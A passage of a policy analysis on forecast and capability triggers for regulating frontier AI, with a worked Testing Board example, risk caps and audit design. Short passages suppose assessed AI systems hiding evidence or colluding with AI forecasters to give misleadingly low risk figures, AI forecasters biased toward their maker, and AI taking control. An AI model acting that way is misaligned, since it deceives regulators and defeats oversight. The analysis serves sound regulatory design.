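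Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies still partly decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. A company can move its forecast date by redrawing its tiers, without changing its view of AI.

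The estimates could still become a useful record. If ten companies each estimated four kinds of risk, the AI Office would have 40 dated forecasts to compare with what happened. These would overlap, as other AI forecasts do, but unlike most scored forecasts, they would directly concern dangerous capabilities.

### AI forecasters inside the companies

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes a full forecast trigger, with AI systems making the forecasts. It would work as follows:

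1. A government agency, or an outside body working for it, builds several AI forecasters from different companies' models.
2. The forecasters get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company.
3. Each one separately estimates the chance of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carries on with its plans.
4. The agency combines these estimates into a headline figure, using a rule it fixed beforehand.
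5. If the figure passes a threshold, the company stops developing more advanced models and people carry out an extensive audit.
6. The company resumes when the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

Abaluck wants each event defined as precisely as a contract on a betting market. In one example, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The forecasters estimate the chance that, by 1 June 2029, at least a million people will have died in an incident to which access to GPT-7 substantially contributed.

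The forecasters assume that the company will not pause, so nobody could score a forecast that led to a pause, and the agency would never learn whether the pause was justified.

Abaluck would therefore test the AI forecasters on more frequent events, such as model release dates, security incidents and the scores of unreleased models. Human superforecasters would supplement the AI systems until these proved as good. In Abaluck's comparison, the best AI forecasters of 2025–26 were about level with the median member of the public and behind superforecasters. Alexander rates AI forecasters higher, but that rating is also based on ordinary questions.

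Forecasts of small probabilities take a long time to check, even for frequent events. Suppose forecasters give each event a 1 percent chance when the true chance is 3 percent. After 100 independent forecasts, there is still about a one-in-five chance that at most one event has happened, in which case the forecasters would look well calibrated.

Abaluck's proposal leaves the threshold open. Under it, a chance of extinction above 10 percent within a year would require immediate action, but a much lower risk could also justify a shutdown. The cost-loss rule can't easily supply a number, because a loss with no upper limit pushes the threshold towards zero.

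The result also depends on how the agency combines different risks. Abaluck mentions using the largest one as the headline figure. For five independent risks of 3 percent each, the largest is 3 percent, but the chance that at least one occurs is 14 percent. The combined figure would meet a 10 percent threshold, but the largest single risk would not.

The rule for resuming gives the company a reason to make its work safer, since that should lower the forecast. But the forecast could also stay high because the forecasters remain unsure, and the pause would then have no end date.

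### A cap of 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes limiting the existential risk from each company's work, and gives 1 percent a month as an example limit. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

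The figure comes from a worked example in which AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In that example, there is a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control during those months. The AI Futures Project guesses that its rule could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42 percent.

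The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about these inputs and calls the threshold "enormously high". For comparison, it cites American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk. If the same progress took 30 months instead of 18, the three companies could reach a combined risk of 60 percent without breaking the rule. In one year they could reach 30 percent, three times the level at which Abaluck would demand immediate action, although Abaluck's figure is for extinction and the cap is for loss of control. Limiting the total would require a fixed budget from which each month's risk is subtracted.

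The weighted average can also hide disagreement, as it did with the town's flood models. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 4 percent, the average is 1.6 percent. The company is then over the cap, even though two of the three assessors put its risk well below the cap.

### Where the monthly figure would come from

Assessors have no standard method for producing such a figure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on best practice. The EU code calls for companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each, but nobody has a comparable list for an AI system that people can use for almost anything.

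Jackson and colleagues compare two leading approaches. One describes scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimates how likely and how severe each would be. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of events that records how the probability of each depends on the others. Assessors can update the network as they receive test results and learn of incidents.

Recording these dependencies can greatly change the answer. Suppose an attack has two stages and one attacker in ten is skilled. Skilled attackers get through each stage 90 percent of the time, and the others 5 percent of the time. Overall, 13.5 percent of attackers would get through any given stage. Treating the stages as independent gives a 1.8 percent chance of getting through both, but the correct figure is 8.3 percent, because most attackers who pass the first stage are skilled.

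Either approach still needs someone to supply the probabilities, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. Their errors multiply along a chain of events. If experts put the chances of the three steps to a disaster at 20, 10 and 5 percent, the estimated overall risk is 0.1 percent. If each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the true risk is 2.7 percent. A company could therefore estimate a risk well below a 1 percent cap when the true risk is well above it.

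Using several risk models would show some of this uncertainty, and Jackson and colleagues list this approach among the field's open questions. But models that take their inputs from the same few experts would share errors, as climate models do. AI assessors also have no past AI catastrophes to help them estimate the size of those errors.

### Whether a cap and a deadline can coexist

Even if assessors could measure the risk, a government might be unable to keep it below a cap without losing its lead over a rival country. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this conflict. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. The regulator promises that the monthly risk will stay below a cap and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late.

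In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of every later system. An amount of knowledge $S$ divides the danger by $e^S$. Let $h$ be the monthly danger of running the final system without any safety knowledge, $c$ the cap and $m$ the most knowledge the company can gain in a month. To bring $h$ below $c$, the company needs at least $\ln(h/c)$ of knowledge, which takes

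$$T \ge \frac{\ln(h/c)}{m} \text{ months}$$

In Gan's scenario, $h$ is about 57 times the cap and $m$ is 0.236, so the company needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and is allowed to run up to 12 months late. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, 30 months is too short and no policy can keep both promises.

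Gan also describes a policy that can keep both. The company first spends a year on safety research alone. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. What the regulator can promise depends on the lowest productivity it can't rule out, given here as a share of the scenario's figure:

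| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it promise both? | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity | Five-year value lost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | | |
| 57–69% | Unknown | | |
| 69% | Yes | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% |

The risk at full speed would be 75 percent. At 69 percent productivity, the policy leaves customers without service for the first 30 months.

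These results follow from a set of judgments, as Gan says. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent, and the year of delay, and Gan worked backwards from them to the productivity of safety research. If a one-year pause cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent, a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger, though nobody has measured safety research in these units.

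Many people would also start from a lower risk. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, and finds that a lower starting risk leaves the productivity limits unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the cap in the same proportion. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and the cap and everything else stayed the same, the formula would require about 6 months of safety research instead of 17, and the two promises would be ruled out only below 21 percent productivity.

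The policy also depends on early safety knowledge still applying to later systems. If half of it is lost as AI becomes more capable, safety research has to be more productive than it is in the scenario. A government that sets a cap without knowing how productive safety research is can't tell how long the cap will delay development. In Gan's simulations, a cap that delays development by a year at the assumed productivity delays it by 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

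### Rules that need no forecast

The AI Futures Project also suggests rules that auditors could check without estimating risk. Companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Or they might be allowed to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. These rules are easier to enforce than a risk cap, but a government that adopts them doesn't know how much risk it is accepting.

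Gan compared several rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. The table shows how each rule changed the chance of catastrophe compared with full-speed development.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | Fell by 15 to 71 points |
| Pause in capability research, with its computing power moved to safety | Fell by 21 to 68 points |
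| Only older models for AI research | Between a rise of 12 points and a fall of 36 |
| Monthly risk cap | Between a rise of 24 points and a fall of 74 |

The cap produced both the best and the worst results. It can raise the risk because it slows development late, when the company is already running a dangerous system, and each extra month adds to the chance that something goes wrong. Early safety research avoids much of this exposure.

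The AI Futures Project prefers a late delay because more capable AI could help with the safety research. In one comparison, Gan found that waiting before a year-long pause brought a real benefit only if safety research tripled in productivity as AI improved and half of the early knowledge was lost. In that case, the best time to start was just over nine months into the 18 months, and the pause lowered the risk by 48 points instead of 45. Starting early therefore looks like the safer choice if nobody knows how quickly safety research will improve, though this too depends on Gan's scenario.

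In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that a company wait a fixed period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Officials would have to define "much stronger", but they would not need a probability to trigger the delay. The delay would be the same whether a model looked safe or dangerous, so his plan also includes outside testing and government power to block risky training.

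*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a theoretical case for a regulator to limit how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, and to adjust that limit as evidence comes in. In the model, people learn about the technology both by using more of it and by waiting, and no one can reverse an increase in its use. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others.

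This rule provably has the best possible worst case. Whatever the company knows, and however it weighs gains against harms within the model, the public does at least as well on average as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly using its own information. A company that goes more slowly than the limit does so because it sees value in waiting for more evidence, which also benefits the public. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the rule partway through.

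This guarantee doesn't put a ceiling on the chance of disaster. The rule also needs a probability, though not a date, because the regulator sets the limit according to how likely it thinks the technology is to be dangerous. Suppose a new system would bring a benefit of 1 a year if it is safe and a loss of 12 a year if it is dangerous. Nobody could withdraw it, but waiting a year would reveal which it is. If $p$ is the chance that it is dangerous, the average results over ten years are

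$$\text{release now: } 10(1-p)-120p, \qquad \text{wait a year: } 9(1-p)$$

Releasing it now is better only if $p$ is below 1/121, or about 0.8 percent. A regulator who estimated $p$ at 0.5 percent would allow the release, while one who estimated it at 5 percent would set the first year's limit at zero.

### RAND's case against automatic trip wires

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues urge caution about any indicator that would trigger a policy automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues argue that capability thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people dispute their importance once AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

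They would still use concrete indicators, but as prompts for officials to reconsider their plans. Examples include AI completing a software project of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

The lack of response to past milestones is weak evidence against automatic rules, because governments had mostly not tied any action to those milestones. It could equally be a reason to commit in advance. Lee County, for example, had thresholds for hurricane evacuation but left the decision to its officials, who waited. Unforeseen circumstances are a stronger argument against automatic rules for AI. A county knows what an evacuation involves, but a government that writes an AI rule today can't be sure that the same response will make sense in three years.

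Some proposals leave the decision to experts. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which countries would pause AI development once AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. The treaty would not need to set a numerical threshold in advance, but the institutes would have to agree on a definition of "unacceptable" when the pressure not to pause was greatest.

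Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each kind of policy to the evidence that bears on it most directly:

| Policy | Evidence to act on |
|---|---|
| Safety and security measures | Demonstrated capabilities, and whether they change the real danger |
| Research funding, training and infrastructure | None needed: continue whatever the timeline |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs | Observed effects on employment, wages and productivity |

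Forecasts still affect what governments prepare. For security, Sarma and colleagues would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because lacking a way to test dangerous systems when they arrive would be far worse than building one too early. Help for workers needs laws and budgets that take years to arrange, so governments should start on them before jobs disappear.

They give both sides of the wider argument about planning for short timelines. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050 instead, the technical staff and testing that governments funded early will still be useful.

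Preparing early for speculative risks takes money away from present problems. Hasty rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, make open-source development harder and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. And if the possible catastrophe is bad enough, the argument for preparing early can justify almost any expense.

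Sarma and colleagues favour measures that are useful on any timeline. That approach supports hiring people who can test AI systems, but requiring licences or ordering a pause may be justified if dangerous AI is two years away and not if it is twenty years away. Officials considering those measures therefore have to judge how soon it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues ask them to state that judgement openly and to plan when they will reconsider it.

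### When a demonstrated capability comes too late

Abaluck objects that capability triggers may fire too late. The tested capability may be a poor guide to the danger, or AI may become dangerous in an unmeasured way before it reaches the threshold. METR found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which supports this objection. Sarma and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they want governments to test systems before release, with access to models that companies have not made public.

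A regulator can also gain time by setting the capability threshold below the dangerous level, much as a river town gains time from a gauge upstream. If the measured capability doubles every $d$ months and the dangerous level is $k$ times the threshold, then

$$\text{lead time} = d\,\log_2 k$$

A threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level gives the regulator eight months to act if the doubling time is four months, but only four months if the doubling time falls to two.

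This rule still depends on a forecast of how fast the capability will grow, but officials can check that forecast every few months. It also depends on knowing the dangerous level, which is much harder to check. If AI becomes dangerous at half the expected level, the first example gives four months' warning instead of eight, and at a quarter of that level it gives none. Abaluck's forecasters could consider signs that no single test covers, such as research notes on a planned training run, but the regulator would have to trust their judgement.

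### Gaming and conflicts of interest

Companies have a reason to influence a forecast once a rule depends on it. Under the EU code, each company estimates its own timeline and defines its own risk tiers. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

Competition can also weaken a threshold after a company has set it. Some companies' safety frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company may want to exceed its threshold because a rival has released a potentially unsafe system. CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories in July to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. If every company can cite a rival as justification, companies could pass their thresholds one after another.

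Companies have already influenced the tests that forecasters rely on. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and how the mathematicians who contributed to the test were not told this until OpenAI announced a new model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking, substantially different from the version it released. A company facing a capability trigger would instead have an incentive to make its model look weaker. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking how much its score rises.

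Risk assessments are easier to influence than test scores because they depend more on judgement. Suppose five assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.4, 0.6, 1, 2 and 2 percent. The average is 1.2 percent, which is over a 1 percent cap. If the company persuades one of the assessors who said 2 percent to say 0.5 percent instead, the average falls to 0.9 percent. The company may then continue, and it would be hard to prove that the assessor was wrong.

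The AI Futures Project warns that officials could use risk assessments to punish a company they dislike. A requirement to spend a fixed share of computing power on safety work is harder to misuse in this way because it is the same for every company and auditors can check it. A company could still label ordinary research as safety work, so the proposal would make companies publish the results and most of the code. Companies would then gain little from mislabeling research, since their competitors could use it too.

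Replacing human assessors with AI systems changes the conflicts of interest without removing them. Abaluck's forecasters would run on models made by the companies they assess. A forecaster built from Anthropic's model, for example, would have access to OpenAI's code and might be biased in Anthropic's favor. Abaluck proposes running the forecasters in secure systems without outside network access, and releasing only their probabilities and a sealed explanation for regulators. The agency would use models from several companies without telling the companies which ones.

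This secrecy protects the code but makes the forecasts harder to challenge. A company that has to stop work because of a probability will want to know the reasons, and a regulator that can't publish them will struggle to show that its decision was fair.

Companies could also hide evidence from the forecasters. Abaluck proposes audits, large fines, loss of permission to train new models and, in serious cases, criminal charges. A company could make the forecasters look unreliable without making a false statement by changing a release date that the agency was using to test them.

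The AI systems under assessment might also hide evidence, or cooperate with the forecasters to produce misleadingly low figures. Abaluck expects that regulators can't entirely prevent this and wants the forecasters to allow for it. A company's forecast risk would then rise when its records looked incomplete, which would give it a reason to keep them complete.

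## A worked trigger for an AI timeline forecast

The rule in this example is invented, and so are its forecasts, its costs and the Testing Board that runs it. It acts on the chance that AI will soon be able to do all of the work of AI research:

> Every three months, the Testing Board publishes the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within 24 months, using the equal-weight average of three named models. At 5 percent, companies start reporting and the Board hires evaluators. At 20 percent, the Board starts testing companies' AI systems, and it stops only if the chance falls below 10 percent. If a system passes the Board's research test while testing is on, its developer pauses development for 90 days.

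### An event the Board can rule on

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) offers one threshold for automated AI research. AI reaches it if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if the company sees, or expects, progress at double the usual rate, plausibly because of automation.

The words "or expects" applied on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. But the invented rule can't count an expected capability, because it uses a demonstrated capability to confirm a forecast, and an expected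 capability is just another forecast.

The Board instead adapts a definition from *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026), which counts AI research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25 percent. No company will fire its staff to test this, so the Board runs pairs of similar research projects for three months, one with human researchers and one without. It rules that the event has happened if the projects without human researchers make more than 75 percent as much progress as the others. A few projects can't represent a whole company, but other experts could at least check the ruling.

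### Three models and their average

Each model gives a lognormal distribution for the time until the event. If the median is $m$ years and the standard deviation of the logarithm (the log-spread) is $\sigma$, the chance that the event happens within $t$ years is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

For the fast model and a horizon of one year, $\ln(1/2)/0.6$ is −1.16, and 12.4 percent of a normal distribution lies below that point.

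| Model | Median | Log-spread | Chance within 12 months | Chance within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 years | 0.6 | 12.4% | 50% |
| Middle | 5 years | 0.9 | 3.7% | 15.4% |
| Slow | 20 years | 1.0 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Equal-weight average | | | 5.4% | 22.2% |

Published forecasts for similar but not identical events range from the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) to 2047 (the 2023 survey of AI researchers). METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) falls between them. It also warns that changing one setting in the AI Futures Project's more complex model could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

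With a 20 percent threshold, testing starts if the horizon is 24 months but not if it is 12. It would not start at 22 months either, because the average would be 19.4 percent. Officials therefore must justify the horizon as well as the threshold, and here the horizon is based on the time the Board needs to prepare. If hiring evaluators takes six months and a first round of testing takes three, a 12-month warning leaves only three months to act on the results. Even if the Board starts immediately, the fast model gives a 5 percent chance that AI research will be fully automated before the first round ends.

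### What can reverse the decision

Three quarters of the 22.2 percent comes from the fast model, so the decision to start testing depends heavily on that model and its weight. The table shows how various changes affect the 24-month figure, assuming testing has not yet started.

| Change | Average chance within 24 months | Does testing start? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | Yes |
| Weights of 0.2 (fast), 0.3 (middle) and 0.5 (slow) | 15.2% | No |
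| Same weights, and the slow model's log-spread doubles | 20.9% | Yes |
| The Board adds a copy of the slow model | 16.9% | No |
| The fast model's median moves to 3.5 years | 11.3% | No |
| A stricter definition doubles every median | 5.4% | No |

The unequal weights are as easy to defend as the equal ones. Someone could give the slow model half the weight because it represents the views of thousands of researchers, or give it less because those researchers had not seen recent AI systems. There is no record of past automations to test either choice against.

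When the slow model's log-spread doubles, testing starts again even though the median is still 20 years. The team behind the model has become less sure of the date, so its forecast gives more probability to both very early and very late dates. A wider spread lowers the chance of arrival within the horizon only when the median is already inside the horizon.

A delay of about two and a half months in the fast model's median, to 2.2 years, is enough to prevent testing from starting. Real forecasts often move further. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, calculated with one of the project's models, moved from 2027 to 2029 between April and May 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. In 2026 the team moved its dates earlier.

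Changing the definition can have a larger effect than any of these revisions. Cotra warns that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, redefining it can easily double or triple their median forecast. Doubling every median in the example reduces the 24-month figure to 5.4 percent, and tripling every median reduces it to 1.5 percent. A company that wanted to avoid testing might therefore find it easier to argue for a stricter definition than to dispute the forecasts.

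The forecasts also need a start date. Suppose a year passes without the event and none of the teams learns anything else. The same formula that gives the chance of a Nankai Trough earthquake then gives the chance for the following 24 months:

$$\frac{35.5\% - 5.4\%}{100\% - 5.4\%} = 31.8\%$$

The original average chance of arrival within three years is 35.5 percent. If the teams instead republished their old medians as "two, five and twenty years from now", the figure would still be 22.2 percent. The predicted arrival dates would move later each time the teams did this, so the Board should require each team to give calendar dates and explain any change to them.

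### A separate threshold for stopping

Suppose testing has already started when the fast model's median moves to 3.5 years, which puts the probability at 11.3 percent. A single 20 percent threshold would require the Board to stop testing. Because the separate off threshold is 10 percent, testing would continue until that median passed about 3.9 years.

The off threshold doesn't protect against every combination of changes. If the Board also switched to the unequal weights, the figure would fall to 8.7 percent and testing would stop. Testing would also stop if the Board used the midpoint of the highest and lowest models instead of the average, because the midpoint would fall from 25.5 to 9.3 percent. The Board therefore has to commit to a method of combining the models before it sees a revision.

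A drawback of separate thresholds for starting and stopping tests is that two countries with the same forecasts can act differently. A country that adopted the rule after the revision would see 11.3 percent and not start testing, while a country that had adopted it earlier would continue. The difference makes sense only if stopping and restarting is expensive. Evaluators who already have security clearance and know a company's systems cost much less to keep than to replace.

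### What happens at each stage

Each threshold is the action's cost-loss ratio. The costs and losses here are invented, and the government caps the losses it counts.

| Stage | Cost | Loss avoided if the event comes | Ratio | Time to set up | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and hiring | $0.1 billion | $2 billion | 5% | 6 months | Yes |
| Outside testing | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% | 3 months after hiring | Mostly, but evaluators will have learned company secrets |
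| 90-day pause | $50 billion | $100 billion | 50% | Days | Work can restart, but a lost lead may not return |

The reporting stage has the lowest threshold because it is cheap, easy to reverse and slow to set up. It would start in every case in the previous table, even with the doubled medians. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests what companies could report, including how researchers spend their time, the share of research spending that goes to capital, and incidents in which AI subverts the research process. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some measures of automation, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits.

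Hiring takes time partly because the evaluators have to be independent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Developers would have six months to do so, according to the news site The Decoder, and a rating and assignment system would keep them from choosing the most lenient evaluator. In the invented rule, the Board hires and assigns the evaluators itself.

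Outside testing doesn't need many people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Most of the invented $1 billion is the cost to companies of staff time, delayed releases and the risk of leaks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists what the two sides have to arrange, including the scope of the work, a secure place to do it, a way to resolve disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The Board should settle these points during the reporting stage, because negotiating them after the forecast reaches 20 percent would use up part of the warning time.

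A pause costs far more, and the forecast alone could hardly justify one. Even if the fast model's probability of the event within 24 months rose to 100 percent, the equal-weight average would rise only to 38.8 percent, below the 50 percent needed to justify the cost of a pause. The Board would also need higher probabilities from the other models, or a different kind of evidence.

The rule must also specify what stops during a pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. It also estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research would postpone full automation by about two months. The pause in this hypothetical example therefore stops the developer from using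 the new system in research or training a stronger one.

### Confirming the forecast with a test

A pause may be too late once AI has fully automated research. The confirming test therefore measures an earlier ability: inventing a method as good as one human researchers have found.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind, in which AI agents were asked to find a new training technique that would match the gains from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of those gains, although the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A test based on one paper is too narrow to justify a pause, because AI abilities are uneven. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, but that GPT-6 still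 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. The Board's test therefore uses five unseen papers, and a system passes if it achieves at least 80 percent of the human gains on three of them.

Suppose that AI passes this test in 80 percent of the cases where full automation is less than 24 months away, and in 10 percent of the cases where it isn't. If the forecast is $p$, Bayes' rule gives the chance after a pass:

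$$p' = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

The last column of the table shows the result for a worse test, which AI passes in 30 percent of the cases where full automation is not near.

| Forecast before the test | Chance after a pass | Chance after a pass, with the worse test |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% (original forecast) | 70% | 43% |
| 15.2% (unequal weights) | 59% | 32% |
| 11.3% (fast model revised) | 51% | 25% |
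| 5.4% (stricter definition) | 31% | 13% |

With the better test, a pass raises the chance above 50 percent for each of the first three forecasts, so the argument over weights no longer changes the decision. At 10 percent, the lowest forecast at which testing can still be on, the chance after a pass is 47 percent, which is close enough to 50 given how rough the cost estimates are. With the worse test, a pass wouldn't justify a pause for any of the four forecasts. Nobody knows such a test's error rates, because AI research has never been fully automated. The Board can at least measure how often weaker systems pass by luck or because they have already seen the answers.

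The rule as written would also fail if all three models underestimate the pace of progress, because the forecast would stay low, testing would never start and no system could pass the test. The Nepal flood rule avoided a similar problem by letting the measured river level replace the later forecast. The Board could start testing whenever a company's own reports show that a system may pass, whatever the forecast. If the forecast is below 10 percent, the Board could require a second pass on five new papers before ordering a pause. Two passes would raise a 5 percent forecast to 77 percent if the errors in the two tests are independent.

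Setting the required ability too high would also defeat the purpose. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects to one of the company's thresholds, which is met only after progress has run at five times the normal pace for several months. It estimates that AI would by then have made about three years' worth of progress. It proposes stopping when an independent body judges that AI can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months, which is a simpler threshold than the Board's test.

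Evaluators may not reach a clear answer either. METR (2026) judged it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. The rule needs a default for such cases. In this example, if the Board can't decide within 30 days, the developer may keep selling its existing systems but may not use the new one for AI research until it does. This costs less than a full pause and gives the developer a reason to supply the missing evidence.

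### A checklist for rules of this kind

The numbers on the right come from the example, so officials should repeat the calculations with their own models and costs before adopting a rule.

| Question | How the example went wrong |
|---|---|
| Can a named body rule on the event, and is the definition fixed? | A stricter definition cut the chance from 22.2 to 5.4 percent |
| Does the horizon match the time needed to act? | At 12 months, the 20 percent threshold was not met; at 24 months, it was |
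| Did officials fix the models and weights before seeing the forecasts? | New weights cut the chance to 15.2 percent, and a copied model cut it to 16.9 |
| How small a revision by one team reverses the decision? | A delay of two and a half months in one median was enough |
| Is there a separate off threshold, and what would defeat it? | It held at 11.3 percent but failed when the weights changed too |
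| What happens when forecasters become less sure? | Doubling one model's log-spread started testing without any evidence that AI was closer |
| Do the forecasts give calendar dates? | Repeating old medians a year later gave 22.2 percent instead of 31.8 |
| Can the forecast ever justify the most expensive action? | One model's complete certainty raised the average only to 38.8 percent |
| How often does the confirming test give a false pass? | A worse test cut the chance after a pass from 70 to 43 percent |
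| Can a demonstrated capability start the process when the forecast is low? | With three slow models, testing would never have started |
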